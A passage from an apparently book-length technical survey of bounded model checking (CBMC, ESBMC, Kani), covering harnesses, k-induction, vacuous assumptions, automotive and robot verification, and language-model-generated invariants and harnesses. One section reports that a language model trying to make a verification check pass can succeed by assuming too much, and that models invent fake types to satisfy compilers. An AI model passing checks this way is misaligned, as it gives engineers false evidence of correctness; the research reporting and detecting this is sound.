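A program is also a transition system. Its state consists of the values of its variables and the current position in the code, and each instruction is a step. In 2004 Clarke, Daniel Kroening and Lerda presented CBMC, a bounded model checker that reads C code directly, so nobody has to build a separate model by hand. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) reports that thousands of developers have used CBMC on real software, including the Linux kernel.

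CBMC usually limits how many times each loop may repeat, and it covers all the code between the loops. For circuits, the bound limits the number of single steps. Such a limit would be awkward to choose for a program, because a loop that copies 1,000 bytes executes thousands of instructions.

### From a loop to a formula

The following C code describes a car that brakes to a stop in front of a truck. As before, d is the gap, v is the speed, and the car loses one unit of speed per step.

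```
int d = read_gap(), v = read_speed();
while (v > 0) {
    d = d - v;
    v = v - 1;
}
assert(d > 0);
```

The assertion in the last line should hold whenever the program reaches it. CBMC has no code for the two functions that read the sensors, so it lets the solver choose their results. Suppose speeds range from 0 to 3 and gaps from 4 to 15.

CBMC first replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. With two copies, the program becomes:

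```
if (v > 0) {
    d = d - v;  v = v - 1;
    if (v > 0) {
        d = d - v;  v = v - 1;
    }
}
assert(d > 0);
```

If the car stops after one pass, the new program skips the inner copy, so it behaves like the original on every run that needs at most two passes.

The next step removes a conflict between programs and logic. In C, "d = d - v" changes the value of d. In a formula, d has only one value, so the same line would force v to be 0. CBMC therefore gives a variable a new name each time the program assigns to it. With d₁ and v₁ for the sensor readings, the first copy becomes

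g₁ = (v₁ > 0)

d₂ = d₁ − v₁ if g₁ is true, and d₁ otherwise

v₂ = v₁ − 1 if g₁ is true, and v₁ otherwise.

The second copy produces g₂, d₃ and v₃ from d₂ and v₂ in the same way.

CBMC then translates the numbers into bits. An int has 32 bits on most current machines, so each one becomes 32 Boolean variables, and subtraction follows the column-by-column rules from the first braking example. This reproduces the machine's arithmetic exactly, including where it differs from ordinary arithmetic. Kroening and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the absolute value of a number. It fails for −2,147,483,648 because the largest value a 32-bit int can hold is 2,147,483,647. CBMC found this input in about 4 milliseconds, using a formula with 221 variables and 203 clauses.

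It did so only after they switched on the arithmetic overflow check. Their first attempt ended with "verification successful" because the function contained no assertions, so CBMC had nothing to check.

Finally, CBMC adds the negated assertion, ¬(d₃ > 0), and gives the whole formula to a solver. If the solver finds sensor readings that make the assertion fail, CBMC prints the resulting run, one assignment at a time.

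### When the bound is too small

Two copies of the loop body are not enough for a car that starts at speed 3, because its speed is still 1 after the second copy and the real program would repeat the loop. CBMC can handle such runs in two ways.

CBMC can add an unwinding assumption after the last copy of the loop body, which restricts the solver to runs in which the loop has ended. This excludes every run that starts at speed 3. At speed 2 the car needs 3 units to stop and has at least 4, so CBMC reports no fault.

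It can instead add an unwinding assertion, which makes the end of the loop something to check:

```
assert(!(v > 0));
```

This assertion fails for a car that starts at speed 3, so the engineer learns that the bound is too small. With three copies the assertion holds, and the solver finds the real fault, in which a car that starts at a gap of 4 and speed 3 reaches gaps of 1, −1 and −2.

| Copies | After the last copy | Result |
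|---|---|---|
| 2 | unwinding assumption | no fault reported |
| 2 | unwinding assertion | bound too small |
| 3 | unwinding assertion | bound sufficient, crash found |

When every unwinding assertion holds, no run needs more passes than the formula contains. The bounded check then covers the whole program, and a result of "no fault" is a proof. If the car always starts at a gap of at least 7, for example, three copies prove that it never hits the truck. Kroening and colleagues prove in the same way that a binary search through 16 numbers never reads outside its array, with a limit of 6 on the loop. (CBMC counts how often the program tests the loop condition, so a loop with 100 passes needs a limit of 101.)

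In many cases CBMC can work out a sufficient bound by itself. Otherwise the engineer has to supply one, because CBMC does not raise the bound step by step as the 1999 procedure did. A loop that waits for messages as long as a device is switched on has no maximum number of passes, so on such code an ordinary bounded check can search for faults but cannot prove that there are none.

A check can take too long even when a sufficient limit on loop passes is known. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, describe a check of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which the virtual-machine software Firecracker uses. For 64-bit inputs the loop never needs more than 93 passes, so a limit of 94 is enough, but the check did not finish within an hour.

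### Harnesses and models of missing code

Large programs produce formulas that no solver can handle, so engineers usually check one function or a small group of functions at a time. They write a harness, a short piece of code that sets the inputs and assumptions for the check. If the braking loop is in a function called stop, which returns the final gap, its harness could look like this:

```
void harness(void) {
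    int d = nondet_int(), v = nondet_int();
    __CPROVER_assume(v >= 0 && v <= 3);
    __CPROVER_assume(d >= 7 && d <= 15);
    assert(stop(d, v) > 0);
}
```

The function nondet_int has no code, so the solver can assign any integer to its result. The two assumptions restrict those integers to 36 possible pairs. The harness resembles a unit test, but it covers all 36 pairs instead of just one.

A harness can also supply new inputs on every pass through a control loop. Kroening and colleagues did this for the part of an autopilot that controls a drone's climb. On each pass, the solver chooses a desired climb rate and a measured one, both within a fixed range. They used the harness to generate test inputs up to six passes long, which exercised nearly all of the controller's conditions to a standard that several avionics guidelines require.

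An assumption removes every run that violates it, from that point in the code onward. If no input satisfies the assumption, no runs remain and every later assertion passes vacuously, even an assertion of "false". Delmas and colleagues therefore advise engineers to review assumptions as carefully as the code.

Functions outside the check need replacements, called function models. CBMC includes models of many standard C functions, and engineers write the others. A model that allows behavior the real function doesn't have can cause false alarms, like the free inputs in the PowerPC study at Motorola, while one that leaves out real behavior can hide a fault. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that should write n entries into an array but writes n + 1. The array has room for 10 entries, and another function supplies n. The check passes if the model of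 that function returns only numbers below 10, but it finds the write beyond the end of the array if the model can also return 10.

A good function model can also make it possible to check a property that depends on timing. Firecracker limits how much data each virtual machine may transfer per second, and an ordinary test cannot try every possible sequence of clock readings. Engineers replaced the system clock with a model that can return any time no earlier than the previous one. Kani, a bounded model checker for the programming language Rust, then found a rounding error that let a virtual machine exceed its limit by up to 0.01 percent.

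A tool can check a function model against the function's code if the model comes from a contract, which states what the function requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its result. When the tool later checks a caller, it uses the guarantee in place of the code and tests whether the caller meets the requirement. A handwritten model of the clock has no code to compare it with, so any proof that uses it depends on the model being right.

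In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested how well handwritten harnesses find faults. They wrote 73 harnesses for four embedded operating systems, then put 89 known memory faults back into the code. The harnesses found 66 of these faults, and 8 more after the team raised the bounds. Ten were missed because the checker ran out of memory. On average, a harness took 87 minutes to write and 61 seconds to run. The harnesses also found 19 previously unknown faults.

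### Induction on programs

Lucas Cordeiro and colleagues introduced ESBMC in 2009. It adopted CBMC's method of reading C code but was designed for SMT solvers rather than SAT solvers. In their paper *ESBMC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) count nine supported language versions, including C, Python, Rust and the blockchain programming language Solidity.

ESBMC also uses k-induction to prove properties of loops that it cannot unroll completely. It adds a third check, the forward condition, to the base case and the inductive step. Like an unwinding assertion, the forward condition tests whether every run has left the loop within k passes. *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction for Fast Bug Detection* (Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole, 2017) illustrates the need for induction with a loop that adds 2 to a total n times, where n can be any 32-bit number. Unrolling this loop completely would take more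 than four billion copies of its body.

As with circuits, the inductive step often fails because of states the program can never reach. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (Beyer, Dangl and Wendler, 2015) gives an example in which a variable s cycles through 1, 2, 3 and 4. One counter goes up when s is 1 and another when s is 2, and the two must be equal whenever s returns to 1. For any k, the solver can start with s far below zero and the counters already unequal. The program then increases s for k passes before it compares the counters and the check fails. The invariant "s is at least 1" excludes these starting states, and the proof succeeds at k = 4.

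Rocha, Ismail and colleagues (2015), in *Model Checking Embedded C Software using k-Induction and Invariants (extended version)*, measured how much such invariants help. They built DepthK, which takes invariants from a separate program analysis and passes them to ESBMC. On 142 C programs with loops, ESBMC with plain k-induction gave the right answer for 70 (49.29 percent), and DepthK for 94 (66.19 percent). These totals include both proofs and faults found. The competition points reported in the paper imply that proofs rose from 35 to 52 and faults found from 35 to 42.

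But on 34 programs from embedded systems, the number of correct answers fell from 18 to 17. Rocha and colleagues attribute this partly to defects in their new tool and partly to invariants that were too weak. CPAchecker, another verifier, solved 27 of these programs with or without added invariants.

DepthK inserted its invariants into the program as assumptions, which CBMC and ESBMC accept without proof. A wrong invariant could have hidden a fault, so DepthK ran another bounded search with a larger k before it reported a program as correct. Beyer and colleagues instead added only invariants that a separate analysis had proved. They also found a faulty program that ESBMC declared correct at the time, because ESBMC's inductive step left one variable at its initial value instead of allowing any value.

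Kani lets engineers supply loop invariants themselves. The tool, developed mostly by Amazon employees, translates Rust programs into CBMC's internal format so that CBMC can check them. For Euclid's algorithm, the main part of the invariant says that a number divides both current values exactly when it divides both original inputs. Kani checks that the invariant holds when the loop starts and that one pass through the loop preserves it from any state where it holds. This check took 0.54 seconds for all 64-bit inputs, while the bounded version had not finished after an hour. However, it proved only that the result is positive. The invariant also implies that the result divides both inputs, but the solver could not derive this automatically.

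Kani has also found faults that random testing missed. In Amazon's implementation of QUIC, an internet protocol, more than 16 million random tests over ten minutes found no faults in a function that calculates how much data fits into a packet. In 20 seconds, Kani found an assertion that fails near a size at which the length field grows from one byte to two. A project to verify Rust's standard library runs more than 16,000 Kani harnesses every time someone changes the code.

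### How 24 projects use bounded model checking

In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (November 2026), Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues studied 2,005 checks in 24 open-source projects, half of which use CBMC and half Kani. The projects include Firecracker, encryption libraries and FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices. The team favored popular and mature projects, so less experienced users may get different results. Only about 5 percent of the checks showed signs that an AI system had helped to write them.

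The harnesses are short, with a median of seven lines, and only one has more than 100. About 63 percent of the checks place conditions on the inputs, 31 percent use function models, and 54 percent set explicit loop bounds. Among the checks with explicit bounds, the median largest bound is only two, although one check goes up to 1,515. Only three projects contain loop invariants.

A bound of two may be large enough. All 24 projects use unwinding assertions, and only two checks failed because a loop needed more passes. But an unwinding assertion checks only the inputs that the harness allows. If a harness limits a message to two bytes, a bound of two or three may cover every allowed run but leave longer messages unchecked. Kolyakov and colleagues could not tell whether engineers had chosen small bounds because they were sufficient or because they kept the checks fast.

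Of the 2,005 checks, 1,896 finished within 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory. When those that needed extra time or memory are included, the share that finished rose to 97.2 percent, with a median running time of 0.62 seconds. No check that finished reported a violated property. The projects keep these checks in their code and run them themselves, so engineers have probably already fixed the faults the checks once revealed.

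Default settings strongly influenced what the projects checked. CBMC projects enabled 97 percent of the default checks but only 53 percent of the optional ones. Kani projects used all the default checks and none of the optional ones. Most projects also had properties of their own. Firecracker, for example, checks that its clock model never runs backward.

### Checks that pass for the wrong reason

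Kolyakov and colleagues found mistakes in the specifications of 35 harnesses, spread over ten projects. A language model had flagged possible mistakes and one of the researchers reviewed them, so there may be others that both missed. One mistake is in s2n-tls, Amazon's library for encrypted connections:

```
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

The programmer wanted to check that a two-byte number, with high byte hi and low byte lo, equals the value stored at dest. But C evaluates "==" before "|", so the assertion compares only the low byte with the stored value, then combines the result with the shifted high byte. If hi is not 0, the combined number is not 0 either, and C treats it as true. With hi = 1 and lo = 0, the stored value should be 256, but the assertion would also pass if it were 7. Parentheses around the expression for the two-byte number would correct the assertion.

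A mistake in x86_64, a Rust library for working directly with processors, leaves nothing to check at all. The harness should separate addresses for which the program must stop with an error from those for which it must not:

```
let p = addr != A || addr != B;
kani::assume(p == panic_mode);
```

A and B are different addresses, so no address can equal both, and p is always true. When the harness checks the ordinary cases, panic_mode is false, so the assumption requires true to equal false. This excludes every input, and the check passes vacuously.

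These two kinds of mistake, and checks that compare a block of memory with itself, affect 21 harnesses in four projects. All 21 pass, and 34 of the full 35 pass. A check with such a mistake does not provide the evidence its author wanted, though this does not mean that the code is faulty.

Measuring which lines a check executes can reveal some of these problems. The median check covered 98 percent of the lines it could reach, but 124 checks covered less than half. In 8 of them, execution ended before reaching the assertions. But coverage would not reveal the missing parentheses in s2n-tls, because the program executes that line.

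Checks that each cover most of their own code can still miss much of the project. Kolyakov and colleagues counted a function as covered if at least one check executed at least one of its lines. The projects had between 35 and 12,570 functions, but their checks covered only between 1 and 264 of them. Larger projects strongly tended to have a smaller share of their functions covered. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean that a larger project always had a smaller share. In FreeRTOS-Plus-TCP, which connects small devices to networks, the checks include code that could call 85 percent of the functions, but they execute only 42 percent.

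### Invariants and harnesses from language models

Writing more harnesses and invariants by hand would take a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it with language models. Invariants are much easier to check than assumptions.

For the braking loop with a starting gap of at least 7, a language model might propose the invariant "the speed is between 0 and 3, and the gap exceeds the stopping distance". A solver can then prove the program correct by confirming that this condition holds at the start, remains true after every pass and implies the assertion at the end, just as it checks a circuit's certificate.

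Suppose the language model proposes "the gap is always at least 4". This holds at the start, but the solver finds a state with a gap of 4 and speed 2, after which the gap is 2, so the checker rejects the proposal. In *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), the SMT solver Z3 returns such counterexamples to the language model, which tries again. As in the work on circuits by Peled and colleagues, a wrong invariant only wastes time.

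A correct invariant may not help to prove the property. "The gap never exceeds 15" passes the first two tests if the car starts within that distance, but it does not help show that the car stops in time. *Quokka* (2025) therefore tests both whether a proposed invariant is valid and whether it helps to prove the assertion. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025), language models produced invariants that passed verification in up to 49 percent of cases. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025) describes a version for ESBMC in which a theorem prover checks the invariants. ESBMC then uses the invariants to replace the loops, so it does not have to unroll them.

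None of these tests applies to an assumption. The solver receives a formula of the form

assumptions ∧ program ∧ ¬assertion

and looks for a solution. Adding an assumption can remove solutions but never create one, so it can turn a failed check into a passed one but not the reverse. Suppose a harness for the braking car assumes a gap of at least 7, but the real sensor can deliver 5. The assumption removes exactly the runs in which the car crashes, and the solver correctly reports that none of the remaining runs is bad. To find the mistake, someone has to look outside the harness, at the sensor or at the code that calls the function.

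A language model that tries to make a check pass can therefore succeed by assuming too much. Amusuo and colleagues asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write CBMC harnesses for 57 functions with 60 known vulnerabilities. They told it what a good harness should achieve but not how to write one. Only 32 percent of its harnesses compiled and checked the intended function, and they exposed 17 of the vulnerabilities. It missed 14 because of inaccurate assumptions or function models, and 17 because the checks ran out of time or memory.

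Wang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *HarnessLLM*, observed a related problem with Rust. After several failed attempts to compile a harness, a language model may invent a type or function that satisfies the compiler but has nothing to do with the real program. Their system checks for these inventions after every attempt and prompts the model to remove them. It starts from a project's existing tests and replaces their fixed values with free inputs. It produced 294 Kani harnesses, taking 145 seconds each on average, which led to the discovery of six real memory faults. It removes the tests' own assertions, so the harnesses check for memory errors and crashes but not for wrong results.

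AutoSOUP, which Amusuo and colleagues built, tries to justify each assumption. It starts with almost no constraints on the inputs, which usually causes many failures. For each failure, a language model proposes a condition on the inputs that would prevent it. AutoSOUP then finds where the project calls the function, and the language model checks whether the callers guarantee the condition. If they do, AutoSOUP records the condition as an assumption. If a caller can violate it and trigger the failure, AutoSOUP reports a fault.

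Using the same language model as Codex, AutoSOUP produced valid harnesses for 93 percent of the 57 functions and exposed 40 of the 60 vulnerabilities. Each harness took about two hours and cost $3 on average. In RIOT, an operating system for small connected devices, AutoSOUP checked a function that copies part of a web address into a buffer. The copy could run past the end of the buffer if the text was too long. AutoSOUP traced the text back to a function that any application can call and found that this function did not check the text's length. This overflow was one of 20 new vulnerabilities the team confirmed.

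The search through the callers is less reliable than a solver's proof. A language model assesses whether the calling code guarantees a condition, and the analysis that finds the callers can miss some, especially when a program selects at run time which function to call.

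## Vehicles and robots whose decisions follow written rules

Many vehicles and robots make their decisions in ordinary code, without a neural network. While the machine is on, the program usually repeats one loop in which it reads the sensors, applies its rules and sends commands to the motors and brakes. If one pass through the loop counts as one step, the program is already close to a transition system. The engineer still has to describe the world that supplies the sensor readings.

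### From a control loop to a transition system

Suppose a car has a main steering computer and a backup. The main computer sends a message every 10 milliseconds. If three messages in a row fail to arrive, the car switches to the backup and stays there.

A model of this rule needs two state variables, the mode (main or backup) and a timer n that counts missing messages in a row, from 0 to 3. It also has an input m, which is true if a message arrives during the step. The engineer leaves m free, like the sensor readings in a CBMC harness, so the solver considers every pattern of lost messages. (A distance reading would be a free number between 0 and the sensor's maximum range.) The transition relation is

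nᵢ₊₁ = 0 if mᵢ is true, and min(nᵢ + 1, 3) otherwise

modeᵢ₊₁ = backup if nᵢ₊₁ = 3, and modeᵢ otherwise.

One requirement might be that the car never relies on the main computer when at least four of the last five messages are missing. This refers to the past, so the model also records which of the last five messages arrived. A single state then shows whether the car meets the requirement, which makes it a safety property. Up to k = 4 the solver finds no violation. At k = 5 it finds this run:

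| Step | Message | Missing in a row | Missing of the last five | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | 0 | main |
| 1 | missing | 1 | 1 | main |
| 2 | missing | 2 | 2 | main |
| 3 | arrives | 0 | 2 | main |
| 4 | missing | 1 | 3 | main |
| 5 | missing | 2 | 4 | main (bad) |

The one message that arrives resets the timer just in time. Of the 32 possible patterns of five messages, only this one violates the requirement, so a tester could easily miss it.

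### A fallback system for automated cars

*Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) describes checking a much larger system of this kind in a project involving BMW. The project concerned cars whose drivers may stop watching the road until the car prompts them to take over. Such a car has to keep steering and braking for a limited time after a fault, so it has a primary control system, a backup, and arbitration logic that selects normal operation or one of three fallback modes.

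The team built the model by hand from the functional specification. Each control unit became a state machine with states such as "ready", "active" and "passive", and each step represented a processing cycle of 10 milliseconds. If a message fails to arrive, the receiver must keep using the sender's last known state for three cycles before it treats the connection as broken. The team put this rule into a separate module that handles all messages between units. The model had about 1,500 lines and 69 state variables. Its 42 failure states covered broken control units, lost communication and power outages.

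The team wrote the requirements as 38 temporal formulas, some with up to 20 variables. Some formulas required the system to start up without getting stuck or to change modes in a valid order. Others required the right fallback mode after any single failure or any two failures. One required that two particular fallback modes never both occur during the same automated drive. The team first wrote formulas like this one with an operator that means "at some point in the past", but the checks took far too long, so they replaced each use of the operator with a state variable that becomes true when the mode first occurs and stays true.

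The order of two failures can affect which fallback mode is correct, so the team planned 1,806 runs, 42 for single failures and 42 × 42 for pairs. With BDDs, the checks for some combinations ran out of memory or were still running after several hours. A bounded check with k = 70 took less than 15 minutes per requirement, and usually 3 to 10 minutes. Checking all 1,806 combinations took about 30 hours on a 40-core machine. Fritzsch and colleagues report no fault in the design.

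Seventy steps cover only 0.7 seconds of driving. Startup takes 15 steps, which leaves 0.55 seconds for failures and the mode changes that follow. The team considered the system stable after startup and again after each mode change. If it returns to the same state each time, including its timers, a failure an hour into the drive has the same effect as one just after startup. But they did not compute a completeness threshold to confirm this, and they acknowledge that the bound may make the results unsound.

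The model also simplifies timing by running all its control units in step, while the real ones exchange messages over several networks and run in varying order. The team tried an older NuSMV option that lets units run independently, but it also let a unit pause for any length of time, which led to many false alarms. The team also assumed that each failure occurs only once per run, though it may last any length of time. This leaves out a loose connection that fails, recovers and fails again, like the one that defeated the timer above.

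### Model checkers on code from Ford

Checking a model built from a specification does not reveal mistakes in the code that implements the specification. Westhofen, Berger and Katoen (2020), in *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code*, tested whether tools could check such code directly. They used two prototype controllers from Ford, one for opening and closing the driveline and one for the clutch. Software had generated their code, 1,354 and 2,517 lines of C, from block diagrams. The team translated Ford's informal requirements by hand into 179 properties, nearly all of them conditions that should hold in every reachable state.

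Eleven of the twelve tools had taken part in the 2019 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers. The twelfth was CBMC+k, a simple extension of CBMC that the team wrote to add k-induction for programs with one endless main loop. Each tool had two hours of processor time and 18 gigabytes of memory per property. For comparison, the team also ran BTC EmbeddedValidator, a commercial product for this type of code that uses CBMC as one of its engines.

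| Tool | Properties proved or refuted |
|---|---|
| BTC EmbeddedValidator | 80% |
| CBMC+k | 63% |
| CBMC | about 20% |
| UltimateTaipan | about 20% |
| ESBMC | 10% |
| Each of the other eight | at most 5% |

The commercial tool proved 100 properties and refuted 43. For most of the remaining 36, it showed that no violation occurs up to some bound.

The endless main loop explains much of the gap between CBMC and CBMC+k, since plain CBMC can search such a loop for violations but cannot prove that there are none. The code also contained many decimal numbers, pointers and operations on single bits, which are hard for solvers, and many checks ran out of time or memory.

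Other failures had little to do with the difficulty of the problem. ESBMC failed on 97 percent of the driveline properties because of a defect in how it passed formulas to its default solver. SMACK produced no results, probably because it unrolled loops only once by default. Westhofen and colleagues had used the competition settings, which evidently did not suit this code. The competition's scoring also deducts many times more points for a wrong answer than it awards for a right one. CBMC+k settled about three times as many properties as any of the competition tools, but its score fell sharply because its results differed from the commercial tool's on three properties.

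Some disagreements between the tools are hard to resolve. UltimateTaipan reported violations of 16 clutch properties that the commercial tool had proved, and no other tool confirmed them. For two other properties, CBMC found a violation within two steps, although the commercial tool had found none within ten. Both test whether two decimal numbers are equal. The result of such a test may depend on whether the processor keeps 64 or 80 bits during a calculation, so a proof for one processor might not hold on another.

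Some violations may be false alarms like those in the PowerPC study, rather than faults in the car, because the team checked the controllers without a model of the vehicle. The team tested only two programs, which Ford keeps confidential, and used tool versions from March 2019. Developers have since fixed some of the tools' defects, so the figures may not reflect how the tools rank today.

Translating requirements takes much of the effort in such projects. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026), which used contracts rather than a bounded check, reports about two person-weeks of work on each of two controller modules from Scania trucks, most of it spent writing the functional specifications. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), language models from OpenAI and Anthropic translated requirements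 from Lockheed Martin, including some for an autopilot that must operate safely near hazards, into assertions that ESBMC then checked. Dantas and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to that of CoCoSim, a NASA tool. However, an assertion that misstates the requirement can still pass, as the faulty handwritten harnesses did.

### Drone autopilots and behavior trees

A drone's autopilot has modes such as takeoff, hold, mission and return to launch. It changes mode when the operator sends a command, or by itself when the battery runs low. A transition system would model this logic well, but the logic is spread across a very large program. PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots, contain more than six million lines of code.

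Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, found 105 previously unknown logic flaws in these two autopilots without model checking. Language-model agents read selected parts of the code, proposed flaws and tested them in a simulator, and the researchers confirmed the results by hand. One flaw appears in PX4 when the operator changes the altitude of the home position during a flight. The drone then uses the new altitude to decide whether it has reached its next waypoint, but keeps flying to the old altitude. As a result, it circles there indefinitely without registering that it has arrived.

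If a model includes both altitudes as state variables, "the two altitudes are equal" is a safety property, and changing the home position violates it in one step. But an engineer would first have to think of that property and find the few relevant variables in the code. The agents needed neither a model nor a list of properties, but their tests cannot show that no flaws remain.

Robot programmers often keep decision logic manageable by writing it as a behavior tree. The leaves of the tree check conditions or perform actions, and each reports success, failure or "still running". A "sequence" node tries its children in order until one fails, and a "selector" node tries them in order until one succeeds. Both also stop at a child that is still running. The robot goes through the tree again from the root at regular intervals, called ticks. A drone might have a selector that first tries "if the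 battery is critical, land" and then "fly to the next waypoint".

*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) translates behavior trees into input for the model checker nuXmv. It uses one transition for each tick, rather than one for each node the robot visits, and gives a variable a new version whenever a node changes it, much as CBMC does with assignments. With one transition per node visit, checking a tree of 519 nodes exceeded the five-minute limit. With one per tick, the same check took 0.24 seconds, and a tree of 2,055 nodes took 2.24 seconds. These checks used BDDs and were complete rather than bounded.

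The team also rebuilt a published behavior tree for a drone as closely as their tool allowed. They checked whether the drone always lands when its battery is critical, and found a run in which it does not. Some nodes in the tree remember which child was running and return to it at the next tick. If the battery is low, the drone starts a navigation task, and if the battery then becomes critical, the tree resumes that task and skips the battery check. The original specification did not mention the battery, so checking that specification could not have revealed the problem.

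BehaVerify can also generate a Python program from the description it checks, which removes one source of error because nobody has to rewrite the checked design as code. Serbinowska and colleagues have run such programs on underwater vehicles and quadcopters. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) describes a way for a robot to execute the formal model itself.

The BehaVerify model still assumes that nodes respond instantly and that nothing outside the robot changes during a tick. On a real robot, messages can arrive late or overflow their buffers. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes separate checks for such problems in ROS 2, software that many robots use to pass messages between programs. Engineers assemble a model from templates for message channels and the scheduler that decides which task runs next. UPPAAL,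 a model checker for systems with clocks, then checks whether tasks finish on time and buffers overflow.

### Checking while the robot drives

A counterexample can also serve as a plan, because a run that reaches the goal refutes the claim that the goal is unreachable. *Counterexample Guided Inductive Optimization Applied to Mobile Robots Path Planning (Extended Version)* (Araújo, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) used CBMC and ESBMC in this way to find short paths before a robot sets off. The points of the path were free inputs, and assumptions kept the path away from obstacles. The assertion was that no path was shorter than the best one found so far. Each counterexample was a shorter path, and the search continued until the assertion held.

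The search was far too slow for a moving robot. In a 10-by-10-meter square, it had not finished after three days with one obstacle or after a week with two. When Araújo and colleagues required each new path to be at least a centimeter shorter than the previous one, the search with one obstacle took four hours.

In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) made the problem small enough to solve while the robot drives. They built a model checker into the control code of a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner and a Raspberry Pi 3. When an obstacle appears ahead, the program builds a 15-state model from the latest scan. The robot can turn 90 degrees left or right, or drive straight. The program then tests the claim that no safe sequence of moves leads to open space. A counterexample is a safe sequence that does, and the program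 uses it as its plan.

The search is bounded because the model has no loops and no plan has more than four steps. But the program explores the 15 states by depth-first search instead of unrolling a formula or calling a SAT solver. It follows one sequence of moves to its end before trying the next.

Planning took between 2.5 and 21.6 milliseconds, well within the 100-millisecond deadline. Two-step plans took 6.6 milliseconds on average and four-step plans took 11.5, probably because longer plans require more processing of the laser scan. An earlier project used a simulated car and the standard model checker SPIN. The check took about 20 milliseconds, but preparing the model and exchanging data took about 3 seconds, during which a car at 100 kilometers per hour travels more than 80 meters.

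Chandler and colleagues compared the planning robot with one that reacts to a single obstacle at a time. In 45 runs each in a dead end, the reactive robot collided three times and the planning robot never did. In two five-minute trials in a larger enclosure, the reactive robot collided six times and spent 89 and 79 seconds back in a dead end. The planning robot had no collisions there, but it once needed three plans in a row to get away from the dead end. The researchers do not rule out that it could get trapped elsewhere. They tested only stationary obstacles, and their method assumes that sensor noise and steering error stay within limits.

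Before deployment, engineers can spend hours on a check that covers every starting state and every sequence of inputs in the model. A check during driving can be much smaller because it starts from the one state the sensors have just measured. But if it covers only the next few steps, it can allow a move after which no safe move is left.

The car approaching a stopped truck is now at a gap of 9 with speed 3, written (9,3). At each step, a program lets the car keep its speed if some choice of later moves avoids a crash within a set number of steps, called the horizon. With a horizon of three steps, the program lets the car continue because (6,3), (3,2), (1,1) contains no crash, but from (6,3) the car can no longer stop in time. With a horizon of four steps, the program finds that this sequence leads to a crash at (0,0), so it brakes at once and the car stops safely through (6,2), (4,1), (3,0).

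A condition on the last state can replace the longer horizon. If the program accepts a move only when the gap afterward exceeds the stopping distance, looking one step ahead is enough. It rejects (6,3), because the car needs 6 units to stop. Chandler and colleagues similarly require each plan to end with a clear path as far as the robot checks.

### When the environment model is incomplete

A common objection to all these checks is that the environment model may omit something that happens on the road. For example, the car that brakes at a gap of 7 or less never hits a parked truck if it starts at a gap of 10 with speed 3, but that proof assumes the truck cannot move. If the truck can roll back by one unit in any step, the car can crash after three steps, with (gap, speed) going through (10,3), (6,3), (2,2), (−1,1).

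One reply is to leave more inputs free. If the engineer adds a variable for the truck's movement and allows it to be 0 or 1 at every step, the solver finds this crash. Leaving inputs free covers any combination of events the variables can express, including ones nobody has thought of. But it cannot cover an icy road if the model has no variable for how well the brakes work.

Allowing too much movement in the model also causes false alarms and makes the search larger. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, model highway traffic on a grid and search for scenarios up to a maximum length. On a grid of 5 by 3 cells, a car that could jump to any of the 15 cells at each step would have about 577 billion paths over ten steps. If it can only stay put or move one cell forward, there are at most 1,024. This restriction makes the search practical,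 but the check then does not cover a car that swerves or reverses. Tulcan and colleagues intend their method for work before deployment, such as generating test cases, and note that planning in a moving car would often have to keep up with ten control cycles per second.

Another response is to monitor the assumptions while the vehicle runs. If the car's speed is 3 and the gap shrinks by 4 in one step, a monitor can report that the truck is moving. Here the warning comes too late, because the car is already at (6,3) and cannot stop in time even if the truck stands still from then on. Monitoring therefore helps only if the sensors can detect that an assumption has failed and the design leaves enough time to react.

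*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The monitors read status data from other parts of the flight software and warn of dangerous mode changes before they happen, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. A faulty monitor could itself endanger the flight, so the team proved that the monitors' C code was correct. The team relied on randomized tests and measurements for evidence that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory.

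## Decisions made by neural networks

In some control systems, engineers train a neural network by reinforcement learning instead of writing the decision rule themselves. The network makes decisions in a simulated environment, a reward function scores the results, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to raise the score. A reviewer cannot read a rule from the finished network's weights, but the network computes its output by ordinary arithmetic, so engineers can use a solver to analyze it.

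### One copy of the network for each step

A typical control network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common choice for this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

ReLU outputs its input x when x is 0 or more and outputs 0 otherwise, so both cases are linear.

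A network with a single unit can express the rule of the repaired car, which brakes at a gap of 7 or less. Because gaps are whole numbers, this is the same as braking when ReLU(8 − d) is above 0. One step of the unrolled formula then looks like this:

rᵢ = ReLU(8 − dᵢ)

dᵢ₊₁ = dᵢ − vᵢ

vᵢ₊₁ = max(vᵢ − 1, 0) if rᵢ > 0, and vᵢ otherwise.

The first line encodes the network. The other two encode the environment, which turns the network's output into the next gap and speed. The next gap is the input to the next copy of the network, so a check over k steps contains k copies, all with the same weights but each with its own variables. For a larger network, the first line becomes one line per unit, and the rest of the formula has the same form.

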